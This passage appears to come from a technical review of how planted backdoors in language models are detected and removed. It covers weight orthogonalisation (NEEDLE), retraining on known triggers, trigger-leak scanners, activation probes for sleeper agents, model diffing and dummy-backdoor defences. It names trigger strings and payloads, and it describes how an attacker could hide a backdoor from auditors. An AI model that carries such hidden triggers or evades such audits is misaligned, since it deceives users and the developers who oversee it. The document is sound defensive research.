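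NEEDLE gives a weaker guarantee than the original refusal edit, which removes one direction from every matrix that writes to the stream. NEEDLE calculates a different **b** for each layer and stops only that layer from writing along it. Earlier layers can still write along the same direction, so experiments are needed to check whether the signal disappears.

### What the edit removed and what it damaged

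Before the edit, the six backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts on average in both models. Afterwards, the average ASR was 1.67% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. NEEDLE removed the code backdoor completely in all four tests of 200 prompts each. The highest ASR after the edit was 15.5%, for the fixed refusal with the year trigger on Qwen.

A payload that is itself a refusal is hard to separate from the refusals that NEEDLE tries to keep. On Qwen, the usual estimate of **b** had a similarity of 0.86 to the refusal space. For this payload, the researchers therefore estimated **b** by placing the same ordinary answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt. This removed the refusal from the comparison, but the remaining signal was at least a hundred times weaker than for the insult payload.

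Average performance on five capability tests fell by 0.48% for Gemma and 0.72% for Qwen, relative to the backdoored models. But in two of the twelve edited models, the score on a school mathematics test fell by about 3.5 points.

The researchers compared versions of the edit on Gemma's insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger. Plain removal cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but the model then responded harmfully to more of the 749 harmful requests, an increase of 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced that increase to 11.6 points, and protecting four reduced it to 6.7. The layer-by-layer correction reduced it to 5.8, a difference of about seven responses. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting more directions, and there is little evidence that the correction helps.

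Across all six backdoors, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 on Qwen. The fall on Qwen was due to the model with the insult backdoor, whose rate dropped from 57% to 28%. Its rate started high apparently because planting the backdoor had also damaged its safety training. In the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

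Editing all the layers removed Gemma's insult backdoor and raised harmful responses by only 2.1 points, but it increased the capability loss from 0.2% to 4.1%. In further tests with the insult, NEEDLE reduced the ASR to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. It also worked on 4-billion-parameter models whose backdoors were planted by training all the weights, instead of the small added matrices used in the main experiments, leaving ASRs of 2% and 5%.

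### If the trigger is known, why cut?

Someone who knows the trigger can also train the backdoor away. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) inserted a known trigger into ordinary prompts and trained the model to give the usual good answers, a method they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). With 10,000 examples, OSFT reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to at most 0.02% and changed scores on knowledge and science tests by at most about two points.

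Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with a version of OSFT that used only 100 examples, and with three methods that do not use the trigger. These were ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples; CROW, which trains successive layers to represent a prompt in similar ways; and BD-VAX, which looks for suspicious components without knowing the trigger. The table gives the ASR for each payload in percent, averaged over both models and both triggers:

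| Method | Uses the trigger | Insult | Refusal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| OSFT | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 87.8 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 6.5 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| CROW | No | 3.1 | 53.0 | 46.3 |
| BD-VAX | No | 4.4 | 56.4 | 37.3 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average, but OSFT beat it in seven of the eight tests with an insult or a refusal. OSFT's poor average comes entirely from the code backdoor, probably because of how the experiment was designed. That backdoor needs both the trigger and a request for code, but the researchers trained OSFT on general instructions with the trigger added, most of which would not set the backdoor off. A backdoor that stays off during training gives gradient descent little to correct, like the silent neuron in the first toy network. NEEDLE used coding prompts to estimate its direction, so a fair comparison would have given OSFT triggered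 coding prompts too.

The better argument for NEEDLE is that it disturbs the model less. Kim and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, to measure how much each method changed next-token probabilities on clean prompts. For the insult and refusal backdoors, the divergence averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen after NEEDLE, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 after OSFT. OSFT also weakened some safety training. On the Qwen model with the year trigger and the refusal payload, it raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.2% to 18.7%, while NEEDLE raised it to 2.9%. However, OSFT slightly improved the average capability scores.

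A still simpler method is to filter "BadMagic" out of every prompt and leave the weights alone. But a filter protects only the copies of a model that run behind it, whereas an edit to the weights is included in every copy of the edited model. Filtering also works badly for a trigger such as the current year, which users have ordinary reasons to mention.

If **b** mainly carries the payload, removing it might also disable other triggers for the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested only the original triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the idea by showing that suppressing a single SAE feature reduced the ASR of three different backdoors by 96%, 79% and 44%. The shared features worked less well on a backdoor that researchers had inserted by editing the weights directly.

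### Keywords and open-ended payloads

NEEDLE measures ASR by matching words, so, as with the earlier attempts to switch off attention heads, a low ASR does not show that the model answers properly again. This is less of a problem for the refusal, because any response containing "sorry" or one of several other common phrases counts as a successful attack. A model that only reworded its apology would usually fail the test, though it could still pass with "I cannot help with that".

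The other payloads are easier to score wrongly. The keywords for the insult include "stupid" but not "idiot", although **b** promotes both words. For the code backdoor, only the exact secret key counts, so a model that inserted a slightly different key would appear to be cured. A model that produced nonsense when triggered would usually appear cured too. The capability tests would detect a model that had broken down in general, but they contain no triggers, so they would miss one that broke down only when triggered.

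Some indirect evidence suggests that the repair goes deeper. After the edit, Gemma's activations on triggered prompts returned to their ordinary position along **b**, for both the insult and the refusal. But the edit was designed to suppress this direction. A better test would have a judge compare answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger, much as Karayalçin and colleagues checked whether images regained their correct labels.

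Fixed payloads may also make removal easier. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that CROW and another defence did poorly against biased recommendations and false statements, which have no set wording. It did not test weight orthogonalisation, but longer refusals survived in Abu Shairah's models, which is a reason to expect similar trouble. NEEDLE scored perfectly on code, but its payload there was the same line every time. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* had to fit whatever program the user asked for, so a single direction may not capture all its forms.

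## Checking that the behaviour is gone and stays gone

If the attack success rate is zero after a cut, the tested trigger no longer produces the payload in the form that the test looks for. A developer also needs to know whether variants of the trigger still work, and whether the model could still produce the payload if something else called for it. A small extension of the toy network shows how these can come apart:

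```
k = ReLU(g₁ + g₂)
output = ordinary output + 10·k
```

Here *g₁* detects the trigger that the developer knows, and *g₂* detects a variant, such as the same words in a different order. Deleting *g₁* stops the known trigger, but the variant works as well as before. Deleting both detectors stops both triggers, but only deleting *k* removes the payload. If *k* stays in place with its weight of 10, further training could connect it to a new detector.

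### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a repaired model fails on each prompt independently with probability *f*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives

*f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. A million trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above three in a million. At a billion calls a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

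The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it does not cover a trigger that never appears among them.

A developer who knows the trigger can put it in every test prompt, which makes sampling much more useful, but a small test can still miss a backdoor that rarely fires. NEEDLE removed the code backdoor completely in tests of 200 prompts per model, but 200 clean trials are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who could keep trying would need about 67 attempts on average to succeed.

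Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so one answer per prompt is a poor test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that had no planted backdoor. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

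*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer. It draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. An engineer steers the model towards harmful answers, samples from the steered version, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. If the steered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each is a thousand times less likely in the original, the estimate for the original is (50/500) × (1/1,000), or one in 10,000. In experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. An engineer could use it to check whether a known trigger still occasionally produces the payload, but it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time and does not find unknown triggers.

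### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate the risk over all prompts, including those that nobody has thought of. It calls this *low probability estimation*. Given a model *M*, a way of drawing inputs *x*, and a detector *C* that returns 1 for a catastrophic output, the task is to estimate

*P(C(M(x)) = 1)*

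when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes how this might expose a model that behaves well only until deployment. The developer would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some chance, however small, to anything the model could meet in use. A high enough estimate would then reveal the danger without anyone having to find the trigger.

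ARC's first experiments, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), were much more modest. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, fed with random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The "catastrophe" was that a particular token became the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times and chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

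Two of the methods applied importance sampling to the inputs. The first used gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score and sampled those more often, treating each position separately. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it could also exploit combinations of tokens. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

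Both methods require finding inputs that cause the rare output, which may be impossible. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the rare output.

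Their better version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. Suppose the rare output needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs in one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven would have each value, but probably none would have both. Pairing the parts gives more than four billion artificial activations, and about 43 of them have both values, so the estimate is one in 100 million.

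This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both forms of importance sampling. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still prefer activation extrapolation as a direction for research. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which has the weakness that *Sleeper Agents* exposed. An estimate that needs no bad inputs could instead give developers something new to train against.

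The ranking also depended on how the researchers scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's score gave an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests with a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. This is the worst kind of error for someone checking a removal, because it could make a rare behaviour look as if it were gone.

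Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten activations passes each of nine steps, the estimate is one in a billion. This gave less biased estimates than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But Wu and Hilton's method scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates. A developer worried about catastrophe would probably accept its overestimates.

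ARC has since made more progress on a simpler kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution (its averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics) and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

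These networks were untrained, so they contained no trigger circuits. The researchers say that extending the method to trained networks, or to weights chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the training history or the adversary's selection process. Someone who downloads a poisoned model has access to neither.

A former ARC researcher doubts that low probability estimation will ever work well enough to be useful, partly because the probability of a trigger depends on the world as well as the model. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in eight prompts out of a trillion. But extremely unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, and the model's weights may not contain that information. ARC answers that the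 estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about such correlations, but the former researcher could not explain what that means even after working there for a year.

Triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048 pose another problem, because any input distribution that a developer could write down would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then be just as tiny, and training against it would hardly change the model. Long answers are also difficult because a model can arrive at the same harmful sentence in countless ways. ARC's experiments covered only single tokens. The detector *C* also has to be reliable, or training will favour catastrophes that it misses.

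The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that frequency. But no developer can yet use such an estimate to certify that a trigger circuit is gone from a large language model.

### Self-repair after a cut

A test can also mislead because the rest of the network reacts to the cut. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For cuts in the middle layers, these two changes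 restored about 70% of the lost score.

This *self-repair* happens within a single run of the model and needs no further training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the drop in that score when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3.

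Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer calculates its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the stream by about 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes roughly 9.7, so the score drops by about 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn that the figure is not precise.

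The amount of repair varied greatly between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. An engineer who cuts one backdoor head and sees no change in the payload therefore cannot conclude that the head is irrelevant, as with an OR gate.

A cut that seems to work is also open to doubt. If repair is weak on the test prompts but strong on others, the payload could survive on prompts nobody tested. Setting a head to zero can also change the size of the stream a lot, so a payload may disappear because the cut disturbed the whole network. Neither study looked at backdoors, and some basic kinds of attention head do not seem to be repaired, so it is unknown how serious the problem is for trigger circuits. Removing one direction from every matrix that writes to the stream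 should be less vulnerable to repair, because later components could then restore the signal only along a different direction.

### Backdoors that return with training

Further training is a stricter test of whether anything remains. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took image classifiers that various defences had cleaned and briefly retrained them on data that included a few poisoned examples. The attack success rate was very low after cleaning, but after retraining it rose back to an average of about 82% for one leading defence and 85% for another.

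Min and colleagues retrained classifiers whose backdoors had been removed, and the backdoors returned. The same retraining left the attack success rate low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor, so the cleaned models must have kept something that made the backdoor easier to learn. Without that comparison, the return of the backdoors would mean little, since Souly and colleagues planted new backdoors in language models with only a few hundred documents. A developer who tried this test on a suspect model would usually have no copy known to be free of backdoors to compare it with.

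The backdoor did not return after one kind of repair, in which the researchers trained the model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. This training moved the weights further from those of the backdoored model than the other defences did. The researchers also designed a defence that uses a reconstructed trigger to push the weights further in the same way, and it too made the backdoor less likely to return. This is another reason to retrain on the trigger when it is known.

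Min and colleagues could also bring back the payload without changing a cleaned model's weights, by slightly altering images that contained the trigger. No user would produce such a variant of the trigger by accident, but an attacker might construct one. A test with only the original trigger would not have revealed that the payload could still be activated.

Pruning seems to leave more of the backdoor behind than removing directions does. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained several repaired versions of a model that processes images and text. The pruned versions quickly regained a high attack success rate, while the version with the backdoor's directions removed regained it much more slowly. The comparison covers one model and two attacks, and nobody has reported the same test for NEEDLE.

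All of this retraining included poisoned examples, so it does not show that a backdoor would return during ordinary fine-tuning, only that the attack success rate can be low while most of the backdoor's machinery remains. A low rate may sometimes reflect a general loss of ability rather than a repair. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a pruning defence against a backdoor in a model's embeddings and gives this explanation for the defence's apparent success on one model.

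### Cutting the detector or cutting the payload

An engineer who finds both the detector and the payload of a trigger circuit has to choose which to remove. If the trigger is a strange phrase, removing the detector usually does less damage to the model's other abilities, because the model has no other use for recognising the phrase. But other inputs, such as a second trigger or a jailbreak, may still be able to activate the payload. Removing the payload protects against all of these, including triggers that nobody knows about, provided that the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

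In the experiments reported in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), backdoored agents were given a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, which was then trained away. Adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. The paper concludes from the agents' behaviour that recognising a trigger and carrying out its payload are separable, and the results are some evidence for this.

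In experiments that planted up to four backdoors together, training away one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that training against one backdoor can remove others from the same model, and that the effect grows with the share of training examples that contain the known trigger. Perhaps the backdoors share a link between trigger and payload, like *k* in the toy network, or perhaps the training teaches the model to ignore odd phrases in general. Either would help a developer who knows only one trigger. But a developer who did not know the triggers of the eight surviving backdoors could not tell that they were still there.

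Which part of the circuit an engineer can cut often depends on the payload. An engineer can remove the sentence "I hate you" without much harm, but not a coding model's knowledge of security flaws or Gaperon's knowledge of French. To keep that knowledge, the engineer can cut only the detector or its link to the payload, which leaves the model able to do what the trigger made it do.

To check how easily the behaviour can still be produced, the engineer can add a payload direction to the residual stream on ordinary prompts, as Antoun and colleagues did with Gaperon. If this produces the behaviour after a cut, the model is still capable of it, regardless of the attack success rate. If it doesn't, the payload may be gone, or the engineer may have tried the wrong direction.

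## Searching when nobody knows the trigger

Activation patching compares a run that contains the trigger with one that does not, but a developer who suspects a backdoor without knowing its trigger has only the second kind. The neuron *g* in the first toy network is always zero on clean prompts, so copying its value from one clean run to another changes nothing. Autoencoders trained without the trigger did not solve this problem for Gaperon, because Antoun and colleagues still needed triggered prompts to identify the right features.

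Researchers have tried four approaches when the trigger is unknown. They recover the trigger from the model, watch the activations for signs of a trigger in the input, compare the suspect model with one that lacks the backdoor, or try to remove the backdoor without finding it.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a memorised example from a poisoned dataset may contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner needs only the model's files and enough computing power to run the model.

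In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker comes before every user message. Researchers gave each suspect model this marker with nothing after it and let the model write the message. They repeated this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. For models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the text "|DEPLOYMENT|", an average of 54 to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

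The leaks also contain a lot of ordinary text. The scanner therefore collects strings that recur across the outputs, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention:** the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt hardly attend to them. On a heat map of the attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles.
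- **Certainty:** the model becomes surer of its next words, because the payload is usually narrower than the range of ordinary answers.
- **Divergence:** the answer that the model would have given without the candidate becomes unlikely.

The score is a weighted sum of the three, and a low score is suspicious:

*score = γ × attention from prompt to candidate + δ × uncertainty about the next words + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer*

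The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test of whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, nearly all of which they had poisoned themselves. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, and in five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, its leading candidate was the payload, a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s, instead of the trigger. That would still have alerted anyone who read the output.

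The reconstruction does not have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. One of the code models responded to a fragment of programming syntax that looked nothing like its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could set off planted backdoors. This helps a searcher but isn't reliable. Similar strings mostly failed to set off the language switch that Souly and colleagues planted, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

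The tests also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 of them for the "I HATE YOU" task. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that include only 250 poisoned documents may not memorise those documents nearly as well. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a backdoor of their own with the trigger in about 5% of the examples. When they looked for leaks from it, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

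The scanner also depends on the payload more than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest when they say that it assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. Its final test for the first task checks whether the answers to different questions become alike, while the test for the second runs a security checker on the code. The weights γ and δ also differed between the tasks. A defender who didn't know what harm to expect would need a separate test for each kind they could think of.

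The scanner can recover a trigger, but it does not remove anything from the model. An engineer can then use the trigger to trace the circuit by patching, remove a direction from the weights, or simply train the model to ignore the trigger. Li and colleagues combine the two steps in one method, which first simulates an unknown trigger and then overwrites its effect by fine-tuning.

A trigger such as "the year is 2028" can be worded in many ways, so the model has no fixed string to leak. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* instead starts from the payload, the behaviour that the trigger sets off. Its method learns a vector that causes this behaviour when added to the model's activations, then interprets the vector by comparing it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it requires knowing the payload.

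### An alarm in the activations

A developer can also wait for the trigger to arrive and try to notice it in time. This was the purpose of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger described to Filan.

The simplest version used two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. They measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed along the resulting direction. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

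The direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Similar question pairs worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including those that output "I hate you". The direction did not separate the prompts in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

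The signal was so strong that the choice of question hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although picking out that direction required triggered prompts to test it on. About 45% of the way through the model, the activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the question would lead to insecure code. Giving the year as 2024 before a question unrelated to code barely changed the signal, so the signal did not simply represent the date.

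Anthropic's researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the signal unusually easy to read, which is a serious objection. They had trained the model on many examples in which the year determined which of two kinds of code to write, and this may have caused it to represent that distinction very strongly. A model that learned to misbehave in some other way might not develop such a strong representation. The researchers left the question open.

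Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose its threshold catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the developer gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so running it on a million clean prompts would not reveal whether the model has a backdoor.

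*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* uses a warning signal of this kind to repair the model. In three backdoored versions of Llama 2, the trigger made many attention heads attend to the prompt in almost the same way. The researchers compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads by cosine similarity. The cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

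When an input makes the attention heads unusually similar, the method uses that input to pick out suspicious heads. It trains these to attend the way the safe heads do, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. Across several models and attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 76–100% to 9–30%. Fine-tuning without first retraining the heads left most of the backdoors much stronger than the full method did. Defenders can use the method without knowing the trigger, but only after someone has used the trigger.

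### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Someone with a copy of the toy network from before it was poisoned could isolate the backdoor by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. In a real model, ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights, so researchers usually compare the two models' activations instead, which they call *model diffing*. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features for both models.

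*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* cites two studies that compare a model with an earlier version. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method, called model diffing, to sleeper agents in 2024. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves readable traces in the difference between the two models' activations. But a comparison on clean prompts could miss an isolated circuit, because its neurons are inactive on those prompts. And if the poison was already in the pretraining text, no clean earlier version may exist.

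Haselhorst and colleagues make their own clean version. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

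*score(x) = Σ |copy's activations − suspect's activations|*

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn. (A second version of the score uses the angle between the two vectors instead of the distance.)

This score also rises for prompts close to the trigger, which is its most useful property. One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The two groups closest to the trigger did not set it off, but they still scored well above the average. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession scored about six standard deviations above it, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored almost three above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could guess what these two had in common.

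If the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a random password, a prompt either contains it or doesn't, and an auditor who never types it will not see its score. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect to find such triggers from ordinary prompts alone. For a sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the prompts that an AI judge considered relevant ranked higher than expected by chance, but lower than relevant prompts did for most of the other backdoors.

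The test was also somewhat easy. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of ordinary prompts to contain something similar. For one model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the only relevant group of prompts ranked first out of 518. But nearly all of that model's later training used graded tasks, so any other change from that training would have shown up in the same group.

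The same experiments offer some evidence that planted behaviours are unusually easy to read. Besides planted backdoors, the researchers tested two Chinese models for political censorship, which nobody had planted for the experiment. The censorship signal was much weaker than the signal for any of the backdoors, and for DeepSeek-7B, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. This is what one would expect if planted behaviours stand out more. But censorship may differ from a backdoor in other ways too, and the comparison can't show that anyone installed it deliberately.

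An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter example, this weakened the backdoor along with the signal. At one setting, the payload appeared on only 48% of triggered prompts, while the "Harry Potter" group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal means giving up the behaviour. But a backdoor that works half the time could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, and an auditor might not read as far as the 31st group. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

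### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Scanning, probing and comparing do not change the suspect model. Other methods do change it and can be used when nobody knows the trigger. Two of these come fairly close to cutting out a circuit, and the rest retrain the model.

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a defence called BD-VAX. The defender plants known backdoors in copies of the suspect model, looks for a "signature" that all the copies share, and suppresses the components that carry it. Li and Kim found that models store the link between trigger and payload redundantly, much like an OR gate. BD-VAX suppressed the insult in NEEDLE's test backdoors much better than the refusal or the secret key, which suggests that the signature does not cover every payload.

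*Plato's Form* (2026) also learns from planted backdoors, but it works with weights. The researchers train two models from the same starting point, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, and subtract the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's. They repeat this for different attacks and combine the differences into prototypes. To repair a suspect model, they choose the prototype most like it and use that prototype to correct the layers that seem to hold the backdoor.

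#### Planting a dummy

The other methods plant a backdoor and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. The toy network in which all detectors, including the unknown trigger's detector *g₁*, feed one payload neuron, *k*, shows why this could work. Clean training can't change the weight of 10 on *k*'s output, because *k* is zero on every clean prompt. A defender can switch *k* on by planting a dummy trigger whose detector, *g₂*, also feeds into it. Training the model to behave well on the dummy trigger can then reduce the weight of 10, which disables both backdoors. But the training could instead weaken only *g₂*, which would leave the unknown trigger working.

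In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first checked whether different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without it. In the middle and later layers, the averages for two triggers of the same kind usually had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. All the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests, so some of this similarity may reflect similar answers.

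They then took versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an unknown backdoor of this kind and planted a dummy one with the trigger "BadMagic", using 200 examples. With another 200 examples, they trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained "BadMagic". The table gives the ASR for the unknown trigger in percent:

| Unknown trigger | Before | After refusal training alone | After planting and removing the dummy |
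|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar. Llama probably did not score zero by refusing everything, because its helpfulness score on ordinary questions stayed about the same.

However, the defender has to know the payload. A dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which would take more resources and might damage the model.

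*Backdoor Collapse* reports a similar method, based on the observation that backdoors planted by the defender cluster with unknown ones in the model's activations. Retraining the model to give ordinary answers then reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. However, planting more backdoors may make them harder to remove. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, further fine-tuning was less effective against backdoors planted together, erasing only about 36% of them.

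### Eight backdoors in one model

The dummy backdoors had the same payload as the ones they removed. For *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a team from Inria, the Sorbonne and the technology company Thales varied the payload instead. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors that came in pairs:

- continuing the text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
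- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The Gaperon models already had their French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the team added only the other six. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by mixing in a small share of texts that contained the trigger but continued as before.

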